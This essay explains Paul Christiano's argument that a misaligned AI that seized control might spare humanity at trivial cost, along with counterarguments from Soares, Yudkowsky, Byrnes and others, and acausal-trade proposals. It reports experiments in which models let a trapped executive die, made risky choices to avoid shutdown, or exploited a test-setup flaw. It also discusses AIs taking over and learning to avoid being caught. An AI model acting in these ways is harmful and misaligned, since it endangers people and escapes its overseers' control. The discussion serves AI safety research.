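# Paul Christiano's argument that a misaligned AI might spare humanity because it would cost so little

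## What would it cost an AI to leave humanity alive?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI which seized control of the world might well leave humanity alive, because doing so would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it would eventually command. With so little at stake for the AI, a very slight concern for humans, or a very slight reason to trade with someone who has such a concern, could be enough to save them. Christiano still thought an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, and that it would be terrible even if it killed nobody. He was disputing the narrower claim that it would almost automatically kill nearly everyone.

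In this debate, a misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers and humanity want. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Christiano still uses "takeover" in that sense. In a November 2026 lecture, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he described a world where AI systems "call the shots" and a person would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. They are finite because the expansion of space carries most galaxies away too fast for even light to catch them. The philosopher Toby Ord counted about 20 billion galaxies within reach in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

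Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he previously led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the now standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He is no less worried about the danger than before, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that most people could die if humanity lost control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

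### Soares's argument from indifference

Christiano first gave his cost estimate in a comment on an April 2023 forum post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a very pessimistic view of AI. Newcomers kept asking Soares why an AI with no ill will towards humans would bother to kill them. In the post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) answered that it would kill them as a side effect of pursuing other things.

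Soares began with the energy stored in living matter. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies before they moved out of range.

Soares argued that an AI would take energy from both the asteroids and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere gave more energy than it took to collect. He was replying to the objection that the AI could mine asteroids instead, since the rest of the solar system holds far more energy. The Sun is a much larger source still. If an AI enclosed it in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all of its light, Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone.

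Soares's other reason was that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might seriously rival the first. He thought killing humans would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt, or building infrastructure that could withstand whatever they made next.

Soares argued that humans, who dominate the planet, have not killed all the cows because they can't yet rearrange a cow's matter into something they would find more useful. He warned that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that those that remain are alive because some people like them. On this view, humans could likewise survive if the AI enjoyed having them around, but they could not count on being useful to it.

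All of this applies only to an AI that is wholly indifferent to humans, as Soares said in the post and repeated in the comments. He acknowledged that a case for likely extinction also needs the premise that the AI will not care about humans at all. He believed this because he thought instilling even a tiny amount of care was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but he did not argue for it there.

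### Christiano's estimate

Christiano accepted that an AI with no concern for humans might kill them for their resources, though he thought other causes of death were more likely. He objected that Soares had left out the quantities, and in a long comment beneath the post he went through, item by item, how much an AI would gain by killing them.

Keeping Earth habitable would be the AI's largest sacrifice. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill a great many people as a side effect. Christiano considered this more important than the Dyson sphere and easier to picture. To avoid it, the AI would have to slow down. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He found MIRI's view of how quickly a superintelligence would develop implausible, but said that on that view the delay would be hours or days.

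He did not show how he converted a month's delay into a fraction of the cosmos, but Ord's figures are enough to calculate it. Each year, about 3 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies pass out of range, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay loses a twelfth of that volume, or about one part in 60 billion. The other rows below use the same rate.

| Delay | Share of cosmic resources lost |
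|---|---|
| About 2 days | 1 part in 1 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth therefore covers any delay from about two days to five years, so the loss could stay within that range even if his guess of a month were far off. The speed of the AI's probes hardly matters, since Ord found nearly the same proportional losses for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

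The AI could also use the biosphere as fuel. If Soares remembered correctly, the biosphere holds at most about as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in ten days. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a finished Dyson sphere would collect that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The fuel would be worth more early on, before the AI had collectors in space, but Christiano called the speed-up from using it a rounding error next to the delay.

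An AI that spared humanity would also need resources to guard against humans. Christiano granted that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict, a danger he counted separately. He thought the problem trivial for a powerful AI, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter in the thread suggested that several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. If watching people takes less than a trillionth of an AI's resources, killing them instead would save very little, though Soares may still be right that killing them would take fewer resources.

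Soares did not dispute these numbers in his replies. He confirmed that he had not thought much about the question, and said he meant the post only to collect basic points. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano "approximately in full", and argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published later by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives similar estimates. It estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of long-run resources. It also separates several things that "leaving humanity alive" could mean. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry boils the oceans outside would take fewer,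 and keeping them only as uploads (digital emulations of their brains) might take a trillionth or less. So an AI with just enough motivation to keep humans alive might still destroy nearly everything around them.

### Why tiny preferences would matter

Christiano expressed the low end of his range in money. The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is $100 a year for all of humanity, and a billionth is $100,000. He thought most human societies would happily spend far more than $100 a year on many minor goals, such as preserving the environment.

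He inferred from this that an AI would need to care only very slightly about human survival to spare us. Suppose that sparing humans takes a share *c* of an AI's resources, and that the AI would give up at most a share *k* to have them survive. It spares them when *k* is greater than *c*. A wholly indifferent AI has a *k* of zero, so it would not spare humans if doing so took any resources at all, and Soares is right about that case. But if *c* is a billionth, any AI with a *k* even slightly above a billionth would spare them. The extra resources would change the outcome only for AIs whose *k* is between zero and a billionth.

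By the same reasoning, if *k* is negative because the AI would rather have people gone, it will kill them even when it gains no resources by doing so. This is why Christiano wrote that "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate" the incidental gains from grabbing more resources. He thought the main question was whether an AI would have such preferences and which way they would point.

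### Yudkowsky and the price of sunlight

In September 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, started from a similar estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity and reached a much bleaker conclusion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, was responding to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He had heard them claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

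Yudkowsky calculated that Earth covers about 0.0000000454% of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Yet nobody can expect a cheque from Arnault just because he could afford it. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that whether he would depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his $170 billion. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to purposes picked at random, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them.

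Yudkowsky also had to explain why an AI would want that last bit of sunlight. He argued that AI companies are trying to build systems that work tenaciously on hard problems. He pointed to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was given a hacking exercise whose target server had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started the server itself and made it output the answer. This example shows persistence at an assigned task, which falls short of wanting all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky also argued more generally that an AI with a hundred odd goals will probably have at least one that it could always achieve slightly better with slightly more energy. Christiano does not need to dispute this, since his estimate already assumes an AI that wants as much as it can get.

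Yudkowsky's essay succeeds against the acceleration、claim it was written to refute, because an AI that doesn't want humans alive won't spare them just because doing so would take few resources. But Christiano's argument adds the premise that the AI has some slight reason to want humans alive, and commenters on the forum copy of the essay complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with it. One of them also pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Yudkowsky clarified that he had never meant to deny Arnault's good deeds, only to say that powerful minds do not give up even small fractions of their wealth for goals in which they have no interest.

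He added that an AI that did care would spare humanity even without a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep everyone alive. That seems right for an AI that cares a lot. The size of the total supply does matter for one that cares only slightly, because the same amount of energy is a smaller share of a larger supply. Earth's sunlight is about half a billionth of the Sun's output, but on Ord's figures it is only about 5 parts in 10<sup>30</sup> of the starlight from all the reachable galaxies. That share is so small that the month's delay accounts for nearly all of what the AI would give up.

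A commenter raised the harder objection that an AI might care about people a little but not enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival, but in an economy that is taking the planet apart, food and breathable air could cost much more than that. The objection also bears on Christiano's argument. A month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. If the AI valued human survival at some fixed amount, say one star's worth of whatever else it wanted, it would refuse to delay, even though a quarter of a galaxy is a tiny fraction of the total. The smallness of that fraction is a reason to expect survival only if the AI's concern grows with its wealth, so that it would give up a billionth of what it has even after learning how much that is.

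### What impatience does to the price

The estimate also depends on the AI being willing to wait. Ord's figures measure how many galaxies a delay puts out of reach, which is very few for a delay of a month. But an AI might value a galaxy less the longer it takes to reach. Economists express this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting.

Even at a discount rate of only 1% a year, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 1,200 of everything it hopes to gain, some 50 million times the loss from departing galaxies. To keep the loss from a month's delay below a billionth, the rate would have to be under about one part in 80 million a year. An AI with a 1% rate would also have almost no interest in galaxies that take millions of years to reach. The things it wanted would be close to Earth, so Earth would be a far larger part of the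 total.

Christiano listed high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people. According to Redwood Research, extremely small motives to keep humans alive no longer suffice if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than a millionth of the value it could otherwise get, which corresponds to a discount rate of roughly a thousandth of a percent a year. Staying below that rate takes great patience, and nobody knows whether future AIs would be that patient.

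Impatient AIs are also less likely to take over in the first place, which partly offsets the risk they pose. Much of the reward would have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead. But a patient AI can also be in a hurry if it is competing with other AIs, because a lead of a few days may win it a much larger share at their expense. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was more likely to cause human deaths than indifference.

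## Why might an AI care slightly about humans?

Even if sparing humanity would take few resources, an AI would need some reason to want people alive. Christiano thought a slight kindness towards weaker creatures could be such a reason, and he defended the idea in a long comment on another of Soares's posts.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that the wish for all minds to flourish, however alien they are, is itself a human value. People may hope an ant queen gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her care about them. If humans want an AI to share this wish, they will have to work out how to instill it. Christiano accepted this, but he objected to a further impression he got from Soares and Yudkowsky, that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them for their atoms.

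### What Christiano meant by kindness

Christiano defined kindness as caring whether the weaker agents that happen to exist get what they want, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would use to help them. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense tries to work out what the actual cows want and avoids doing anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it, while someone who merely likes the look of cows might be happier with artificial cow-shaped objects. He considered only tiny amounts of kindness, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species but not for a big sacrifice. He set aside AIs that actively want people gone.

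Christiano estimated that humans collectively would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. A millionth of the world's yearly output is about $100 million. Humans do kill cows, but he thought they do so because it meaningfully helps them achieve other goals, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such kindness. He asked why humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would be a million times kinder than that.

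Apart from the human example, Christiano argued that the more parts a mind's preferences have, and human preferences have many, the more chances there are that one of them is kind. Suppose an AI has 300 separate preferences, each with a 1% chance of being kind. If those chances are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one preference is kind, and a single preference out of 300 could easily carry more than a trillionth of the total weight. But if one training process makes either all 300 kind or none of them, the probability stays at 1%. Christiano acknowledged that the argument is stronger the less correlated the preferences are. It also only works if each preference's chance of being kind is something like 1%, and not one in a quadrillion.

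Christiano thought selection would do little to remove such slight concern for humans, since an agent that gives up a trillionth of its resources is barely worse off than its rivals. He concluded that whether an AI would care slightly about humans depends on what kinds of minds a given process tends to produce, which nobody can work out from selection alone.

### Was human kindness an accident?

One objection compares Christiano to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then draws a target around the bullet hole. Every evolved species might look at its own quirks and conclude that they are common. Christiano replied that this would be a fair complaint if he had argued that AIs will probably like art because humans do. Humans ask about art only because they happen to like it, but any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI was going to kill them.

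Another objection is that human kindness is a misfiring of care for babies and relatives. Christiano answered that developers select AIs for doing things humans like, or for appearing kind, which seems at least as likely to misfire into real kindness. A related explanation is that a genome is too small to specify a brain precisely, so evolution produced crude, overly broad instincts. He replied that humans can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet still care a little about all of them. AI training is imprecise in different ways, and he had seen no persuasive argument that only evolution's kind of imprecision leads to kindness.

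Christiano granted that humans are only one example, but he thought the opposing guess, that kindness must be rare among possible minds, had even less evidence behind it. Soares later paraphrased the argument, without endorsing it, as starting from roughly even odds. In his paraphrase, details of human history might lower the odds to 10%, but not to 0.1%, especially for such weak preferences.

Yudkowsky argued for much lower odds by listing about ten accidents in human evolution. Early humans had to trade favours and couldn't keep explicit track of who owed what. They mostly lived among allies, used empathy to predict one another, and later developed religions that taught universal moral rules. Christiano summarised the view as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs a chance close to zero.

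Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a template, and that the simulated feelings leaked into their own, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike body or brain to use as a template. Soares made a similar point earlier in *Niceness is unnatural*, arguing that a very different mind would fill in the many details of niceness very differently. *Against empathy-by-default* adds that brains can attach entirely different feelings to somewhat similar situations, so empathy isn't automatic even in mammals.

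Christiano thought a list of ten accidents supported his view. If each accident makes a species somewhat more or less kind, and other species have their own accidents, the effects partly average out. The relative variation in kindness between species with ten such influences is only about a third of what it would be with one. But if kindness requires all ten accidents, a longer list makes it less likely. If each has an independent 50% chance, all ten occur in only one of 1,024 cases.

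The supplement sometimes describes human moral history as this kind of chain. It argues that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all humans, played a large part in mostly ending slavery, and that humanity may have needed such a stage before it could regard all thinking beings as moral equals. Christiano's argument requires much less, since a species could fall far short of that ideal and still spend a billionth of its wealth on weaker creatures.

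### What if training continues after the AI is smart?

Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were fairly dumb, and kind feelings were a useful shortcut for creatures that couldn't work out when to cooperate. If evolution had kept shaping people as they became smarter, kindness would eventually have faded. AI developers do keep training their systems as the systems become smarter.

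Christiano doubted that ordinary training would remove an AI's kindness. It would do so only if being kind made the AI score worse, and kindness mostly improves the score. But he agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough on cases where kindness significantly lowered its score.

Competition between AIs could have the same effect after training ends. In a later discussion of the debate, one commenter warned that AIs which are better at seizing resources would multiply, and that slight concern for humans would fade over many generations. Another replied that an AI could care slightly about humans and still do whatever was necessary to keep its power, delaying its kindness until it was secure. Humans would have to survive until then, however. In an all-out race that overheats the planet, an AI willing to use a billionth of its resources on people might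 be unable to build the shelters they would need.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares called Christiano's notion "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he saw many other ways to satisfy preferences. An AI might grant everyone's wishes within some budget, and only the people who chose their wishes most carefully would survive. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

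Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. The low price doesn't protect the fish, because Soares isn't trying to save the $5. He would rather spend it on an outcome that he likes better and that is still close to what the fish want. An AI with a small budget for humans could likewise spend it on an outcome it prefers to the one we want.

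Christiano replied that most people who tried to help some creatures, and found that the creatures really disliked the help, would try something else. He imagined a weaker species wondering whether humans were about to murder it, and argued that ordinary respect for its autonomy would be enough to stop them, without a perfect theory of what the species would want after long reflection. Soares answered that the creatures might never object, because they could agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

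By the end of the exchange, Soares said he found it somewhat likelier than before that a misaligned AI would let people live but "warp them in some direction it prefers". He was willing to give that possibility at least a one in a thousand chance and hadn't decided how much higher to go.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not in the way that matters." They argue that giving an AI some human values is very different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI might rule humanity forever by the moral standards of the 2020s. It might decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its preferences would also distort one another. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that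 wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change humans too.

Several of these futures contain living people, so they are better evidence that survival could be awful than that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares call them examples, not predictions. They expect that an AI would never come to care about people even in these ways, because they guess that people's readiness to care a little about almost anything they come across is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. One commenter on the 2023 exchange pointed out that not wanting to die is a simple and deeply rooted desire, so almost any attempt to give people what they want should account for it.

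### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, thought an AI might start out with something like kindness and then lose it through further thinking. As it became far more intelligent, it would revise the concepts behind its values, and he expected "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" to stop being a coherent concept. The AI might conclude that minds that already exist deserve no more consideration than minds it could create. He thought he might well reach that conclusion himself.

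Christiano read this as a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a very long time, and he didn't believe they would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Even a 99% reduction wouldn't settle the matter, because it would cut a millionth to a hundred-millionth, which is still ten times the high end of his estimate of the share of resources needed to spare humanity.

Habryka replied that Christiano had misread him. He suggested that an AI might come to think of "what humans want" the way modern people think of their ancestors' gods. People stopped organising their concerns around those gods because the concept no longer seemed to describe anything real, not because anyone decided to be harsh to them.

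Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found it implausible that most humans would end up preferring to let humanity die out. He added that people often commit themselves before they have finished reflecting, so a preference that wouldn't last might still have lasting effects. An AI that cared about people could likewise commit early to keeping them alive. Another commenter argued that a mind with any kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would find horrifying. Habryka answered that the result would horrify us, not the AI. That seems right for an AI whose idea of kindness already differs from ours, but he gave no way to estimate how often reflection would lead an AI to stop protecting people who are already alive.

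### Does imitating humans pass on their kindness?

Christiano noted in 2023 that AI models learn by imitating humans, who are known to be kind. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, developed the point in a critique of the book. Evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. A model trained on human text learns concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers shape its behaviour, which makes them more likely to become part of its motives. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, still thought it quite plausible that the motives of today's models are strange. He also accepted that a world optimised hard for slightly wrong values would be roughly worthless to humans, unless those values gave some real weight to something exactly right,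 which is the exception Christiano's hope depends on.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), the researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) agreed that imitation makes today's language models non-ruthless. But he argued that imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know. To go further, an AI has to search for actions that bring about the results it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He argued that this search tends to turn a harmless-sounding goal into a ruthless one. For example, an AI that wants a human to be happy may drug them by force, and an AI taught that lying is bad may learn only that getting caught is bad.

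Byrnes asked readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new science, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thought this selection would have to be based on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text.

A commenter objected that humans invented science in this way without becoming ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave humans, and says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent. If he is right, human inventiveness shows that kindness and great ability can go together, but not that training will produce both. His argument also strengthens the one that Christiano found compelling, because it describes a kind of training in which getting results matters more and more. But it doesn't show that the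 AI's concern for people would fall to exactly zero. The AI that drugs people to make them happy would still keep them alive, and would fit Soares's description of warping them.

### How today's models treat people under pressure

Experiments give some idea of how well current models' concern for people holds up when it conflicts with something else. In June 2025, Anthropic tested models by giving them control of a fictional company's email while an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the models often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency, though Anthropic called the scenario "highly improbable".

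The wording of a prompt can also greatly affect how often a model makes risky choices. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested small models under threat of shutdown. Qwen3-8B made risky choices in 8.2% of cases, but the rate rose to 46.4% when it was also told that fulfilling its mission was the most important thing and that it would become "nothing" once shut down. The same addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 4.1% to 9.9%.

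These results are evidence against the hope that models will always put people first, but they are less relevant to Christiano's much weaker claim. In these tests the model stands to lose its mission or its existence, whereas Christiano's AI would give up only about a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity. A model that lets someone die to avoid being replaced might still refuse to kill when it would gain almost nothing.

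Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured this kind of trade-off in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then choose between doing harm to protect a goal and refusing, which meant losing the goal. Adding the importance and severity scores together explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model leaned more towards harm as the goal became more important and more towards refusing as the harm became more severe. That pattern fits Christiano's picture of an agent that gives people some weight. But the harms went only as far as 100 deaths, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a superintelligence deciding the fate of billions.

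Jaipersaud and Creager also found that a low rate of harm can be misleading. If a model does harm in 10 runs out of 100, refuses in 10, and reaches no decision in the other 80, its harm rate is only 10%, but it chose harm in half of the cases it decided. In the more realistic simulations, where the model had to work through several steps, they traced low harm rates mostly to runs that reached no decision. A more capable model might reach a decision more often.

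Further training can weaken a model's preference for helping people. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of a model on different descriptions of its users and then had them choose between tasks that would help different parties. The original model's scores imply that, other things being equal, it would choose helping the user over helping a third party about 83% of the time. Training on descriptions of antisocial users lowered that figure to about 54%. Even training on descriptions of prosocial users reduced the measured appeal of helping anyone.

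*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises research finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, and that in some contexts models value their own well-being above that of humans. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily weaken Christiano's argument from messy preferences, because a mind can rank its options consistently and still care about many things. The finding about consistency therefore doesn't show whether a small concern for people disappears as models grow.

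Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in training is little evidence of how an AI will behave once it is smart enough to reshape the world, because it will then have options that no test offered it. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count, but how much depends on whether a superintelligence develops from today's models with their motives largely intact. If Byrnes is right that it would get its abilities from a different process, the behaviour of current models, good or bad, would be little evidence of how it would treat people.

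## Could an AI spare humans as part of a trade?

An AI with no kindness might still keep people alive if someone would reward it for doing so. Christiano thought such rewards mattered more than kindness, to the extent that the two can be separated. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argued that humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. He estimated that this is more than an AI would lose by sparing them, so both sides could gain from a deal. Christiano gave each version of the argument only a sentence or two, and other people have since worked out the details.

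Humans who had just lost control of the world would have little left to offer an AI, so any reward for sparing them would have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is another version of history, in which humanity succeeded in building an aligned superintelligence. The humans there could simulate young AIs that believe they have just taken over the world, and give real planets to the ones that treat the simulated people well. An AI that really has taken over can't be sure it isn't in one of those simulations, so it may treat humans well.

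A large enough universe contains many agents that reason alike but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a way for them to cooperate without simulations or a particular partner. For example, an AI might want paperclips while a distant civilisation wants living creatures to survive. If the AI decides to devote a billionth of its resources to what other agents value, that decision is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will do the same, and some of them may make paperclips.

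An AI could also make an ordinary trade with aliens. As it spreads through space, it might meet a civilisation that would give it a star in exchange for some humans, or for the brain scans needed to recreate them. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to keep the scans.

Simulation offers and ECL are usually counted as acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. ECL depends heavily on how an AI makes decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Someone playing against a near-copy of themselves might cooperate because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice. But a player who considers only what their choice causes would betray the copy, and an AI that reasoned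 this way would ignore ECL.

According to *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an agent that accepts ECL should care less about promoting its own values over other values that apply to the whole universe. Christiano thought this was enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, but he had not yet written up his reasons. Even if ECL works, it would protect people alive today only if enough distant agents want existing creatures to survive and would not be equally happy with new ones.

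### Matolcsi's offer of ten planets

David Matolcsi gave the fullest account of a simulation offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traced the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. He proposed that if humanity succeeds and spreads through space, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI.

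To earn the reward, a simulated AI that takes over must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

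| | If the world is real | If the world is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI spares humanity | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets |
| The AI does not | Loses nothing | Gains nothing |

Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. Sparing humanity is the better choice when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. This assumes that the AI values every extra planet as much as the last, trusts the simulators to keep their side of the trade, has goals it can pursue on planets outside the simulation, and would lose only one planet by sparing humanity.

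Matolcsi recognised that delaying the AI's expansion could lose it much more. Allowing for aliens who might claim some regions first, he estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources within reach. He thought the winners could easily offer one part in 10 million of their own resources in return. The ratio is still ten to one, so the threshold is still 1 in 11.

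He would give the full ten planets only for leaving people physically alive and in peace. An AI that killed everyone but kept them running as uploads would get two. If uploads took practically no resources to run, the AI would be choosing between eight extra planets in a simulation and one extra planet in the real world, so it would need a *p* above 1 in 9 to prefer living people. A trading partner can therefore get an AI to choose the kind of survival that takes more resources, but only by offering more for it.

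Running more simulations raises *p*. Suppose humans succeed in 1% of histories and an AI takes over in the other 99%. If the humans in each successful history run ten simulations, there are 10 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, and *p* is about 9.2%, just above the threshold. They would hand over 100 planets in each successful history.

Soares objected that the number of simulations is irrelevant to this argument, because an AI that wants paperclips doesn't care how many copies of itself exist. He is right about such an AI, because winners could make it an equally good offer by accurately predicting its behaviour once and then giving it 100 planets. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideal reasoner but thought that a young AI might not be one. A participant in a more recent exchange, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, pointed out that simulations can also influence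 an AI that considers only the effects of its own actions. If such an AI is in a simulation, behaving well causes it to get the reward.

Matolcsi admitted that an AI might refuse to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it had never seen. Many politically shrewd people would also refuse.

### What humans can't bargain for

Soares had already argued in October 2022 that better decision theory would not make an AI generous. Agents that cooperate with their copies do so because it gets them more of what they want. They would still betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move stays the same whatever they do.

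He thought that humans who build an AI and hope for gratitude are in the same position as the rock. For a deal to work, they would have to release the AI only if it was going to keep its promise, and they can't read its mind well enough to know. They would release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one, so the AI would gain nothing by being honest. Anyone who could check its intentions that well could probably build an aligned AI instead.

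This is a strong argument against bargaining with an AI that humans have just built. It doesn't rule out Matolcsi's offer, because those making the offer already have an aligned superintelligence to examine the AI for them, and they reward the AI only if it behaves well.

Soares also considered a plan in which the AI gives humans half the universe and they use some of it to reward simulated copies of the AI. If the rewards come to 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% when it could have kept everything. Asking for a smaller share doesn't solve the problem, since humans can't give back more than they were given. Matolcsi agreed, so in his proposal the rewards come from histories where humans won without the AI's help.

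Another plan was to punish simulated AIs that refuse to cooperate. Soares replied that a sensible agent ignores threats, because giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi opposed such threats too, mainly on moral grounds. He wanted even an AI that refused the offer to be glad that someone had created it.

Greenblatt thought that Soares's 2022 post was right about large shares of the universe but failed to refute the more important claim about tiny ones. The people Soares was answering could settle for somewhere between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, yet much of the post was about getting half. Greenblatt thought that when Soares returned to tiny shares near the end, he almost conceded that humans might get one. This criticism seems fair, because an AI that would never give up half the universe in return for 1% of it might still give up one planet in return for ten.

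### Would the winners pay?

In the comments on his post, Soares discussed whether humans in histories where they succeed might give up resources to save humans in histories where they fail. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, so the successful humans would rather keep their resources than secure a little space for the others. Matolcsi answered that many people would happily give up a few distant planets to save an Earth, and that only those people would need to contribute. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, about 80 people could cover the loss from a year's delay, though they would need to offer more to make the deal attractive.

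Some commenters doubted that anyone could make such a promise today and be held to it. One compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them. After other commenters warned that firm commitments could expose people to blackmail, he softened his pledge. He promised to support the plan, and to spend a significant share of his own resources on it if necessary, unless a serious new objection turned up.

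Soares also pointed out that the winners wouldn't know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the winners would struggle to work out which kind had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi's answer was to divide what the winners give among the kinds of AI in proportion to how common each kind is. If there are 100 equally common kinds, the paperclip AI takes over in 1% of the losing histories and receives 1% of what the winners give. Its losses and gains are both a hundredth of what they would be if it were the only kind, so it still gains ten planets for each one it gives up.

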